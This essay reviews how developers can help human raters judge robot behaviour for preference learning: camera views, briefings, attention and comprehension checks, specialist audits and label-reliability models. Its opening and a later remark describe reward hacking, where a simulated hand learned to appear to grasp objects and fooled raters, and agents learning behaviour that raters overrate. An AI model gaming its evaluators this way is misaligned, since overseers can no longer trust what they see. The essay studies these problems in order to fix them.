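OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp objects, using the judgments of people who watched it on video. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help raters judge depth. OpenAI reports that this dealt with the problem but gives no figures for how much the raters improved.

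These raters knew what grasping was, but from that camera even the engineer who built the robot could have mistaken a hand in front of a ball for a hand holding one. A rater watching *Frozen Lake* can see the whole board but might still mark the best move as a mistake because they do not know that the ice is slippery, and an extra camera would not show them that.

A developer can find out what raters are missing by showing the same clip to someone who knows the system well. If the expert gets it wrong too, the raters need a better view. If the expert gets it right, the raters need to know more about the system. Some questions require both. To judge whether a motor is overheating, a rater needs a temperature reading, which an ordinary camera doesn't provide, and needs to know what temperature is too high.

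Lang and Forré draw the same distinction. They also mention that people who have seen and understood a behaviour may still be unable to put a number on how good it was, a difficulty that neither cameras nor briefings address.

### Better views

A robot's hand often hides the object it is handling, so the obvious remedy is a second camera. Lyu and colleagues used three cameras for their kitchen tasks, partly because a gripper that is still close to an object it has put down can look as if it is holding it. They also gave their automatic judge images from six moments in the last second of each attempt, since an object may still be settling or an appliance may switch on late.

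Raters with several camera views need to know which one to trust. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) gives an AI judge rules for this that would also suit people. The front camera shows the layout of the scene and the robot's approach, while the wrist cameras show whether the fingers have closed, where they touch the object and whether it is slipping. If the views disagree about a grasp, the judge should usually go by the wrist view. *ROVER* (2025) found that AI judges did worse with fixed cameras beside the robot than with one on its wrist, probably because the object or gripper was sometimes out of sight. People may handle a partly hidden object better than these models, but they also can't see an object that the robot's hand blocks completely.

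Raters should also see the scene as it was before the robot started. Lyu and colleagues found that an AI judge with only the instruction and the final pictures may fail a robot for leaving a cabinet door open when the door was already open at the start. Such a judge matched human verdicts on 82.5% of attempts, compared with 96.8% for the full *PROVE* method. *PROVE* also used a picture of the target object and a generated picture of the goal, so seeing the starting scene accounts for only part of the gain.

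A robot can sometimes show whether it is holding an object by trying to lift it. In *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability* (2026), a robot hand closes on an object and tries to lift it 10 cm and hold it for three seconds. A program labels the grasp stable if the object ends up at least 5 cm higher than it started. These labels matched manually checked ones in 92% of 10,000 trials, although the hand sometimes hid the object from the camera. A rater could use the same test to check whether a hand is holding a ball or is only in front of it, since a hand that is only in front of the ball cannot lift it.

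### Drawing in what the camera does not show

Some experimental evidence suggests that lines like the ones OpenAI added help. In *Visual enhancements in pick-and-place tasks*, people steered a simulated robot arm using either a flat display or a stereoscopic one, which shows each eye a slightly different picture. The stereoscopic display was generally better, but people did equally well with a flat one that had a suitable perspective, a grid and reference lines. The study measured how well people moved objects, not how well they judged someone else's movements, though both depend on seeing depth. The annotation tool in *ST-VLA* (2026) shows a three-dimensional view next to the ordinary camera picture, and annotators who place a label in one immediately see where it falls in the other.

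More information on the screen does not always help. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017) asked 32 novices whether a robot arm would hit any of the blocks on a table. The blocks partly hid one another, so no single viewpoint showed them all. Everyone judged the same 14 movements in three ways. First they watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision. Then, with the arm still, they judged the planned movements once on a monitor with a movable virtual camera and once through a headset that drew them over the real table.

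| What people used | Correct | Average time per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The real arm, with a stop button | 60% | Not comparable |
| A monitor with a movable camera | 66% | 19.4 seconds |
| A headset overlay | 76% | 12.0 seconds |

The monitor was not significantly better than watching the real arm (p = 0.065), even though people had already seen the same movements once. Many found it awkward to move the virtual camera with a mouse, which suggests that developers of a rating project should choose two or three good angles themselves instead of giving raters a camera to control. The comparison between the headset and the monitor is fairer, because half the participants used the headset first and half used the monitor first. Even with the headset, people were wrong about a quarter of the time.

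An overlay can also show force, but a rater who sees that a joint is producing 12 newton-metres of torque still has to know how much the joint can take. Showing the torque as a percentage of the joint's limit provides that context. An overlay is most useful when the rater has to weigh the force against something else, as when judging whether a robot was right to squeeze a slipping peach harder.

### Facts about the system and clips of its behaviour

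Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limits, such as a vehicle's unusually limited turning radius, before asking for their preferences. Written facts are easy to provide, and every rater gets the same ones. But Dandekar and colleagues warn that raters may need technical expertise to understand them.

Wording can remove some of that difficulty. A turning radius of 8 metres means little to most drivers, but they can picture a car that needs 16 metres to turn round when an ordinary one needs about 11. A payload of 3 kg is easier to apply as "six full glasses, but not eight". For *Frozen Lake*, "the ice is slippery" is too vague, because raters also need to know that the player goes in the chosen direction only one time in three. The briefing should also be short. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) notes that the document describing GPT-4's abilities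 and limits runs to more than 60 pages, and suggests building lighter explanations into the system's interface.

Some things are easier to show than to describe, such as how a robot recovers from a stumble. Dandekar and colleagues suggest collecting preferences in rounds during training and showing raters clips of the latest version of the agent between rounds. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* points out that a system's abilities may change, so explaining them once is not enough.

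Dandekar and colleagues did not test either recommendation. The videos in their experiment changed raters' preferences, but neither was meant to portray a particular car accurately. The advice about clips is also in tension with their argument that raters should judge by what the agent will be able to do after training, because the latest clips show what it can do now. Early in training, those clips may show a car that cannot stay in its lane, and raters may then mark down manoeuvres that it will soon manage safely. A briefing could address this by also forecasting the car's strengths and weaknesses after training, as Dandekar and colleagues suggest.

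The choice of clips also affects how people judge an agent. In a user study in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people watched selected moments from several agents' play. Those who saw only low points and rare situations could conclude that all the agents failed equally. A mix of good and bad moments gave a better picture, but no selection method worked for every agent in every situation.

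A random sample of clips is unbiased but could easily miss what raters need to see. If a robot falls in 5% of its deliveries, ten random clips will include no fall about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$). Showing one success and one failure, on the other hand, suggests that the robot falls half the time. A developer can avoid both problems by deliberately including a fall and telling raters how often the robot falls.

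### Practice and operating the system

Instead of only reading that the ice in *Frozen Lake* is slippery, raters can press "right" and watch the player slide up. The chance of making three moves without a slip is only one in 27, so a rater who plays for a minute will almost certainly discover the rule. Playing is a poor way to learn about rare events, though, and people don't always try the right things. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* warns that informal experimenting can leave people with incomplete or inaccurate ideas of what a system can do. It is better to give raters exercises that include the moves they are likely to be wrong about than to rely on free play.

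Operating a system also teaches people more about its body and dynamics than about the agent's skill. Someone who steers a simulated car smoothly round a bend learns how the car handles, but the program that will drive it may be much clumsier. Raters therefore need to watch clips of the agent as well as operate the system themselves.

Raters can practice by judging sample clips and then seeing the right answers with reasons. This kind of feedback seems to work better for teaching a rule than for improving people's sense of physics. Worked examples helped crowd workers judge a car's left turns, but feedback did not help people predict which towers of blocks would fall. A developer can expect practice to teach raters what counts as a stumble, but can't rely on it to help them see whether a robot is about to tip over.

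### Three ways to change how raters answer

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether raters would follow a particular formula when they compared clips. It used the delivery-van game from earlier work comparing the partial return and regret formulas. The van loses a point for each ordinary move, gains one for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination, and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Suppose one van collects a coin while driving away from its destination, and another drives straight towards its destination without collecting anything. Partial return favours the first van, and regret favours the second.

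In the first experiment, the researchers showed raters each clip's partial return or regret, without telling them to use it. This was a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate these numbers would not need raters.

The second experiment trained raters to work out one of the two quantities themselves. They studied a detailed example and judged 18 practice pairs, 12 of them with feedback. They then judged 50 new pairs by answering an on-screen question directly about the quantity they had learned, such as "which path has the highest score so far?" In a follow-up, people trained on the van game but judged clips from a spaceship game with different rewards.

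The third experiment changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Other raters saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to encourage judgments based on partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to encourage judgments based on regret. A follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. When outcomes are random, regret differs from the change in expected return, a formula that also gives credit for ending up in a good position by chance. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage judgments based on this formula.

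The table gives the share of answers that matched the target formula. The numbers of raters are for the intervention and control groups.

| Intervention | Target formula | Raters | Match, control group | Match, intervention group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
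| | Regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Rewording, game with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 and 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| | Regret | 10 and 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing raters a number changed many of their answers, but the comparison with the control group probably exaggerates the effect. One van ended its trip early in about 21% of the control group's pairs, compared with 46% for the group that saw partial return and 41% for the group that saw regret. Such pairs are likely easier to judge, because one van has already arrived or hit a sheep.

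In the van game, training significantly affected people's answers for both formulas. In the spaceship game, people trained on partial return still followed it, but training on regret made no difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning two games and a difficult calculation tired people out. People trained on regret did report more difficulty focusing than those trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale), and they rated themselves worse at the calculation (4.6 against 6.0 out of 7). There was also less room to improve, because the control group's answers already matched regret 73% of the time.

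Rewording the question significantly affected how closely answers followed the target formula only when that formula was partial return. In the game with tunnels, judging by how well each formula predicted the answers, the wording meant to encourage the change in expected return significantly shifted them towards regret instead. A developer should therefore test a new question on a few people before using it, even when its meaning seems obvious.

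After the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests treated their answers as separate evidence even when they came from the same person. One or two unusual raters could therefore have made a noticeable difference. The researchers also excluded and replaced many people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred a clip with the worst possible ending, including 19 of 49 in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first rewording experiment. All of these people had practised driving the van, so practice does not guarantee that raters understand or pay attention. Because every group drove the van, the experiments do not show how much driving it helps.

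In most cases, the rewards learned from the changed answers led to good driving more often than those learned from the control group's answers. The clearest exception was the group trained on partial return in the original game. Its answers followed the formula closely, but the learned rewards often led to poor driving because the clips didn't cover enough of the situations needed for learning. The partial return formula needs pairs in which one clip ends sooner than the other, and the randomly chosen clips included too few of the right kind. Adding 50 artificial answers about such pairs improved the results.

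### Whose preferences the answers express

One objection to briefing raters is that they may repeat the developer's opinions instead of giving their own. After the training experiment, the researchers asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 for never to 7 for always. Those trained on regret averaged 6.3, and those trained on partial return averaged 4.2. Yet both groups followed their rule in about 75% of their answers. Many in the partial return group must have chosen clips they did not think were better, and the developer could not have discovered this from their choices.

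Ordinary instructions can have the same effect. The scoring guide in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) allows at most one collision with surrounding objects in a "medium" performance when a robot moves one object near another. A rater who thinks any collision is unacceptable has to set that view aside. Telling raters what their answers are for may also influence them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm.

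Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they changed how people applied their goals, not the goals. Everyone learned the same points for coins, sheep and destinations. If an intervention had only taught people more about those points, their answers should have fitted both formulas better than the other groups' answers did, but they didn't. This is evidence that people can apply one goal in different ways, but not that a briefing would leave people's own goals unchanged, because the researchers supplied the goals in this game. A householder who rates a robot waiter already has opinions about speed, noise and spilled water, and a briefing might change those too.

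The reply is more convincing when the briefing sticks to facts about the system. A customer in a hurry and a cautious one can both use the fact that "this robot slips on one wet step in twenty" and still disagree about how fast the robot should go. Telling raters that "slow deliveries are better" settles that disagreement for them. A developer can therefore check whether people who want different things could all accept each sentence in a briefing. The choice of facts can still steer raters, for example if a briefing lists every way the robot can fail but leaves out how rarely it does.

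In specialist work, the developer may want to change the raters' standard. For example, crowd workers who learned the three conditions for the critical view of safety were supposed to adopt the surgeons' standard. This is legitimate, but because the workers were taught that standard, their agreement with surgeons is not independent evidence that it is right.

### Learning or compliance

After reading that the ice is slippery, two raters may both start to prefer cautious moves, one because they now expect the player to slide and the other because they think the developer wants caution. To tell them apart, the developer needs to ask questions that they would answer differently.

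A developer can test whether raters have understood a fact about the system by changing the situation so that the fact no longer favours the same choice. If the developer removes the holes from *Frozen Lake*, for example, "down" is no longer safer than "right" on the square next to the goal. A rater who understands how the ice works should then lose the preference for "down", while one who has only learned that "down" is the approved answer will probably keep it.

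Raters can also predict what will happen next, such as where the player might end up after pressing "up" on a square that the briefing did not mention. The right answer does not depend on anyone's preferences, and guessing what the developer wants does not help. Paying for correct predictions would give raters a reason to say what they really expect.

A control group that receives encouragement without information would also help. Some raters would read how often the player slips, while the control group would read only that the developer values caution. If both groups' answers changed equally on every kind of pair, the facts would have added nothing. The control group could also help explain why changed beliefs accounted for only part of the change in feedback in the experiment by Shaheen and colleagues.

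The spaceship experiment came close to such a test, because raters had to apply what they had learned to an unfamiliar game. But the question on the screen was still about the quantity they had learned, so raters who followed partial return may have just been following instructions. Asking them "Which path do you prefer?" would have been more informative.

Developers would learn the most from testing the trained agents. A developer could tell one group of raters how often a robot slips, ask a second group only to be cautious, and give a third no briefing. The developer would then train a robot on each group's answers and measure its falls and delivery times on wet and dry floors. If the facts improved the raters' judgment, the robot trained on the first group's answers should slow down on wet floors and keep its speed on dry ones. If the facts only made the raters more cautious, that robot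 will probably be slow on both.

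## Checking whether the answers can be trusted

A developer can learn a good deal about whether raters understood a briefing by checking the raters and their answers, which costs less than training several robots. These checks can start before anyone labels a clip.

### Predictions before labelling

Asking raters for predictions can reveal false beliefs before labelling starts and test whether a briefing worked. The developer can stop a clip halfway and ask what the robot will do next, or ask how many of its next 20 deliveries will end in a fall. Shaheen and colleagues asked for a prediction of this kind, a rating of how likely Elfie was to slip.

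The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. Suppose the robot falls once in 20 deliveries. If raters' guesses scatter around that figure, averaging them will remove most of the error. If nearly all raters guess five falls, they share a false belief, which the developer should correct before collecting any labels.

Asking raters how sure they are is a poor way to check their answers. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, had 41 people assemble a model aeroplane using tools laid in front of Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper's camera covers about 54 degrees, while people can see more than 180. Participants asked Pepper for a tool if they thought it could see the tool, and otherwise fetched it themselves. They were right 66% of the time, with an average confidence of 5.7 out of 7. When a headset drew blocks on the table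 at the edges of Pepper's view, accuracy rose to 95% among the half of the participants who tried this design, but their confidence was almost the same, at 5.9.

The researchers did not reveal during the task whether Pepper could see a tool. Developers should also withhold this information, because telling raters the answer changes the belief being measured. Asking raters to briefly explain their answers also helps. In another design, panels ran from Pepper's eyes to the table to mark where its view ended, and some participants mistook them for beams that lit up what Pepper could see. Their wrong answers alone would not have revealed this misunderstanding.

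Open questions, like the one Dandekar and colleagues asked about the car's skills, can reveal beliefs that the developer never thought of, but someone has to interpret the answers. Open questions are most useful in a small pilot, where the answers can suggest which predictions to ask for later.

### Planted items that test understanding

Once labelling starts, the developer can mix in clips with known answers. Dandekar and colleagues used crash and red-light pairs for this, but the pairs tested only attention, because even a rater who was badly mistaken about how well the car steers could answer them correctly.

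A planted item tests understanding only if a rater with the false belief would answer it differently from one who understands. On the square next to the goal in *Frozen Lake*, a rater who thinks the ice is firm chooses "right" and one who knows it is slippery chooses "down". For the robot waiter, the developer could plant a clip of normal walking in which the body dips at every step. A rater who has not learned how this robot walks will call the dip a stumble. The known answers should come from the robot's log or from several specialists, since one developer's opinion may be wrong too.

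The developer should score items that test attention separately from items that test understanding. Suppose eight of ten planted items test attention, two test understanding, and the pass mark is eight, as it was for the practice pairs in *RobotArena ∞*. A rater with the false belief can get both understanding items wrong and still pass. If all ten items test understanding and offer two answers each, then with the same pass mark, a rater who guesses will pass about 5% of the time, and a rater who has a 90% chance of getting each item right will pass about 93% of the time.

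Pass marks can also be too strict. Some participants who failed Dandekar and colleagues' attention checks may have watched carefully but disliked having to say they were "extremely" confident.

The developer should remove raters who fail attention checks, but those who fail comprehension checks may only need a better briefing. If most raters fail the same item, the developer should rewatch the clip before blaming them, because it may not show what they needed to see.

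### "Cannot tell" answers

Raters who have to choose will guess when they cannot tell which clip is better, and nobody can identify the guesses afterwards. A "cannot tell" button prevents some of this guessing. It should be separate from "equal", which is a judgment about the clips. The developer can also ask raters whether they could not see what happened or did not know what to look for, since the two problems have different remedies.

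The overall rate of "cannot tell" answers can hide a bad question. If raters answer "cannot tell" 1% of the time on five questions about the waiter and 25% of the time on the sixth, the overall rate is only 5%.

Simulations usually treat skipped questions more simply. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) imitates them by removing labels at random. Real raters are more likely to skip the same difficult clips, and dropping those clips distorts the results. Suppose 10% of the 800 deliveries where the tray is visible end in a spill, as do 30% of the 200 where it is hidden. The true spill rate is 14%, but a developer who discards the hidden deliveries will report 10%.

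Raters may rarely answer "cannot tell" and still not know enough. The people who misjudged Pepper's view were fairly confident, so most of them would probably not have chosen that answer.

### Repeated items

*PrefMoE* points out that the same person may judge the same pair of clips differently on two occasions. To measure this, the developer can show some pairs again hours or days later, with left and right swapped to catch anyone who favours one side. If a rater is right with probability $p$ each time and the mistakes are independent, the chance $s$ of giving the same answer twice is

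$$s = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A rater who is right 90% of the time will therefore repeat 82% of their answers. Working backwards gives an upper limit on accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1+\sqrt{2s-1}}{2}$$

A rater who repeats only 82% of their answers cannot be correct more than 90% of the time. There is no matching lower limit on accuracy, because a rater who mistakenly believes the ice is firm may choose "right" every time. Twenty repeats measure one person's repeat rate only to within about 17 percentage points either way.

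Repeating the question is better than showing raters their earlier answer and asking whether they stand by it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between unfamiliar texts, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Raters comparing robot clips may likewise accept a choice they never made.

### Raters who agree and are wrong

Raters can pass an attention test and give the same answers when asked again while sharing a false belief. In the made-up example below, two raters judge whether a robot was at serious risk of falling in each of 100 clips. Both assume a robot is in danger whenever it wobbles and safe whenever it looks steady. The correct answers come from the robot's sensors.

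| Appearance | Sensor record | Clips | Rater A answers "at risk" | Rater B answers "at risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Safe | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| Wobbly | Safe | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Steady | At risk | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wobbly | At risk | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The raters agree on 98 of the 100 clips, and Cohen's kappa is 0.95. But rater A is right on only 70 clips and rater B on 68. Someone who answered "safe" every time without watching would be right on 80.

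Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges make the same mistake. They studied language models that accept false claims, but the algebra works for any two raters who answer yes-or-no questions. If the raters are wrong at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

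If A's and B's errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10% of clips. Both are wrong on 30%, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.95.

Recruiting a more varied group of raters may help less than developers hope. When Gorbett and colleagues paired language models from different families rather than the same family, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method of reading the models' judgments, and rose slightly by another.

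Asking raters the same question in opposite ways can expose some of their shared errors, even when the correct answers are unknown. If a rater says that a robot was at serious risk of falling, and later says that it was never close to falling, at least one of those answers must be wrong. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of models' written answers, contradictions of this kind revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the test. They would reveal none of the errors that A and B share, because both raters would apply their false belief consistently to both questions.

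Statistics based on disagreement also can't detect errors that all raters share. *Wrong Together* (2026), which studied programs that simulate survey respondents, found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all of them. Adding the same error to every program did not change how much they disagreed.

### The specialist audit

To find out how often raters are right, the developer needs answers from outside the group. A specialist can judge a random sample of the clips without seeing the lay answers. Suppose the answers match on 180 of 200. The match rate is 90%, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. For a match rate $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

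$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Here the range is about 85% to 93%. If the specialist judged only 50 clips and 45 matched, the range would be 79% to 96%. Specialists also disagree with one another, so a second specialist should judge part of the sample to show how high a match rate is realistic.

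The overall figure can conceal a question that lay raters cannot answer. The 180 matches might divide like this:

| Question type | Audited | Matches | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, such as whether anything spilled | 160 | 157 (98%) | 95% to 99% |
| Risk of falling | 40 | 23 (58%) | 42% to 71% |
| All | 200 | 180 (90%) | 85% to 93% |

The raters are excellent at judging outcomes, but they may be no better than chance at judging the risk of falling. The developer should therefore choose a sample size for each type of question, not just for the whole audit.

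Within a question, the most informative clips are those where appearance and measurement disagree. In the earlier example, all of A's mistakes were on steady-looking robots at risk and wobbly robots that were safe. If such clips make up 5% of a project, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten. The developer can instead audit 100 of them and 100 others, then weight each group by its true share. If raters match the specialist on 40% of the conflicting clips and 97% of the rest, the overall rate is

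$$0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.97 \approx 0.94$$

Without the weights it would appear to be 68.5%.

A program can find these clips by comparing ratings with the robot's log. Where there is no log, a good way to find them is to look for conflicts between a rater's own answers. In *RoboArena*, preferences and progress scores did not match in 11% of comparisons. In one of these, both programs failed to put a cloth on a screwdriver and got the same score. The evaluator preferred the one that left the cloth near a banana, because the other left it near neither object. A specialist could judge whether leaving the cloth near the banana counted as progress.

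Many raters may share a shortcut: they pass a delivery that is mostly good when it should pass only if every part is good. *Averaging Bias* (2026) offers a test for this shortcut, designed for judgments of whether a text is faithful to its source. From accurate answers about the parts, the developer calculates the share that are good and a strict score that is 1 only if all of them are. If raters' overall verdicts follow the share at least as closely as the strict score, the raters are probably using the shortcut.

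### Estimating reliability from the labels alone

Audits cost money, so statisticians have developed ways to estimate each rater's reliability without known answers. Most build on a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes the simple one-coin model, in which each rater has the same probability of being right whatever the true answer is. The two-coin model allows different accuracies when the true answer is yes and when it is no, so it better fits a rater who calls everything dangerous.

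Let $x_l$ be 1 if rater $l$ answers yes and −1 if they answer no. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the one-coin model gives

$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{answers})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{answers})} = \prod_l \left(\frac{C_l}{1-C_l}\right)^{x_l}$$

Suppose four raters are right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. If the best one says yes and the other three say no, the odds of yes are $9 \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{1.5} \times \frac{7}{3} = 3.5$, so the probability of yes is 78% despite the three votes against it. The worst rater's "no" is evidence for yes, because that rater is usually wrong.

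The $C_l$ are unknown at first, so the program estimates them in rounds, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes. It can begin with the majority answer for each clip and measure how often each rater matches it. It then uses those accuracies to recalculate the probable answers, uses the new answers to recalculate the accuracies, and repeats until the figures stop changing much. An extension called GLAD also estimates how easy each item is. A shared false belief can distort that estimate too, because a clip looks easy if everyone gives the same wrong answer.

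The key assumption is that raters' answers are independent once the true answer is fixed (*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, 2024). Suppose five raters judge 100 clips. Three think that wobbling always means danger, and two know that it doesn't. All five are right on 70 clips, but the three make the same mistake on the other 30. Judged against the majority answers, the three look perfect and the two look only 70% accurate. Further rounds strengthen the mistake, because the three now have more weight as well as more votes.

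More clips of the same kind would not help, because the wrong account fits the labels better. Trusting the three uninformed raters implies 60 apparent mistakes, 30 from each informed rater, while trusting the two informed ones implies 90. But if a specialist supplies the right answers for ten of the 30 disputed clips, the account in which the two informed raters are reliable fits better.

In a simulation from *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026), 100 to 400 human labels were usually enough to correct a bias shared by 20 automated judges. The correction worked less well when the judges were nearly identical and measured something only partly related to what people wanted.

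### What recent tests have covered

Tests of methods for unreliable raters have mostly used random mistakes. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) estimated the reliability of several trainers while an agent learned from them. The trainers were simulated, with the same four accuracies as in the example above and independent errors. Agents that assumed an accuracy of 80% did badly when the true figure was 60%, 40% or 20%, while agents that estimated the accuracy did well at every level.

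These agents also received the environment's own reward, which gave them some evidence about who was right. A project that relies entirely on raters has no such check. Erskine and colleagues also found that feedback was more useful on moves the agent was uncertain about. In a simulated adult with diabetes, blood glucose stayed in the target range 89% of the time with feedback on those moves and 80% with feedback on random moves. They used no human raters and acknowledge that real people could introduce biases.

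*PrefMoE* used real crowd labels, from 100 people for simulated walking and maze tasks and from ten for robot arms. Its reward model combines four smaller models, or "experts", differently for different clips, so it can learn several standards of judgment at once. On the walking tasks, robots trained with it scored 84.3 on average, while those trained with a similar reward model without experts scored 77.4. When the researchers reversed an extra 30% of the labels at random, *PrefMoE* kept 88% of its score and the simpler model kept 74%.

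The crowd labels contain whatever systematic errors those people made, but the experiment did not measure those errors, and the errors it added were random. The method is designed for raters who differ. If all 100 people thought that wobbling meant danger, none of the four experts could learn otherwise, because there would be no disagreement to learn from.

Filtering out suspicious labels can make a shared false belief more harmful. In Huang, Levy and colleagues' *TREND* (2025), three reward models select training labels for one another, keeping those that best fit their predictions. With a few expert demonstrations, robots succeeded more than 80% of the time even when 40% of labels were randomly wrong. But if most raters share a false belief, correct labels from an informed minority may fit the predictions worst and be discarded.

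Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested systematic errors by scripting raters to make mistakes on particular kinds of pairs, such as similar clips or clips with very different joint torques. At an error rate of 10%, a leading filtering method did worse with systematic errors than with random ones in 83% of cases across three simulated robots.

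Systematic errors, however, sometimes did less harm than random ones. A vision-language model got 46% of comparisons wrong when judging pictures of a cart balancing a pole, yet the agent learned far better than it did with the same share of random errors. Most of the wrong answers were about nearly identical pictures, where a mistake does little harm. A developer therefore needs to know which clips raters get wrong as well as how many.

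### When to move a question to specialists

The developer should set a target accuracy before the audit. If the whole interval for a question is above the target, lay raters can keep answering that question. If the whole interval is below the target, a specialist or an instrument should take over. If the interval contains the target, the developer should audit more clips. With a target of 85%, lay raters would keep the outcome questions in the audit above, but a specialist or an instrument would take over the question about the risk of falling.

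The earlier checks suggest what to try first:

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Raters make the same wrong prediction | Brief them and test again; use a specialist if the error remains |
| Many say they could not see | Change the camera view or use an instrument |
| Many say they did not know what to look for | Explain the standard, or use a specialist |
| Raters change their answers on repeated clips | Simplify the question or ask more raters |
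| Raters agree but fail the audit | Use a specialist or an instrument; do not add raters |
| Raters fail only where appearance and measurement disagree | Move only those clips |

The developer should send specialists a random sample of the clips on which lay raters agree, as well as the clips on which they disagree. Gorbett and colleagues measure the share of the more accurate judge's errors that disagreement exposes. For raters A and B, that share is zero. They disagree on two clips, and A is right on both, so sending only those clips would show specialists none of A's 30 mistakes.

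Cost matters too. Let $c$ be the cost of an answer and $p$ the chance that it is right. A specialist is worth paying for when a wrong answer would cost more than

$$\frac{c_{\text{specialist}} - c_{\text{lay}}}{p_{\text{specialist}} - p_{\text{lay}}}$$

If three lay answers cost $0.60 in total and their majority is right 90% of the time, while a specialist charges $5 and is right 97% of the time, the specialist is worth paying for when a wrong answer costs more than about $63. A missed spill on a tiled floor probably costs less than that, and a missed collision with a customer costs far more.

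The audit should continue as the robot learns, using the newest clips. An agent trained on ratings tends to find behaviour that raters overrate, so a specialist may have to answer in the third month a question that lay raters answered well in the first.

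## Correcting for raters' beliefs when learning from their answers

An audit may show that raters consistently misjudge one kind of clip. A specialist can judge those clips instead, but doesn't know how much the eventual customers mind a spill or a delay. The raters' mistaken answers still contain some of that information, and a learner can recover it if it has a good account of what the raters believed.

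People approved of OpenAI's simulated hand when it stopped in front of an object because they believed they were seeing a grasp. An ordinary learner would treat stopping there as good. Lang and Forré point out that a learner that accounted for people's mistaken belief could attribute the approval to grasping, and reward real grasps from then on.

This kind of correction recovers what raters want, but it can't fix their factual mistakes. If raters say a robot was in no danger of falling but its sensors show that it was, the developer should use the sensor data.

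### Finding the beliefs first

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studied people who operate a system rather than rate it. Someone who presses an unexpected button may have an unusual goal or may be mistaken about what the button does. The researchers ruled out unusual goals by starting with tasks whose goals they already knew.

A program watches the user attempt these tasks and searches for the dynamics under which the user's actions would make most sense. It assumes that the user chooses each action with probability

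$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_{\text{belief}}(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_{\text{belief}}(s,a')}}$$

where $Q_{\text{belief}}(s,a)$ is roughly the total reward the user expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$, given what they believe about the dynamics. When the user moves on to a task with an unknown goal, the program keeps the estimated beliefs fixed and searches for the reward instead.

The same two steps work for comparisons. Take the earlier choice between a safe move worth 0 and a risky one that ends in +10 or −10, with a true failure rate of 70%. Suppose a developer tells raters these stakes and they choose the risky move 88% of the time. If $\alpha = 1$, the risky move must seem worth 2 points to them. Its value is $10 - 20q$ when it fails with probability $q$, so they must believe it fails 40% of the time.

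In a new task, the same move wins a prize of unknown value $v$, and failure still loses 10. The raters choose the move half the time, so its expected value must seem to them to be 0. Using the failure rate they believe, 0.4, gives $0.6v - 4 = 0$, so the prize is worth about 6.7 to them. A learner that used the true rate, 0.7, would solve $0.3v - 7 = 0$ and get 23.3, which is 3.5 times the correct value.

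Data from one task is not enough to identify a user's beliefs about a whole system. If the user heads for only one target, all of their actions are consistent with a belief that every button leads straight there. Tasks with different targets rule this explanation out. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the estimated beliefs to outcomes that some button could really produce, which helped in some cases.

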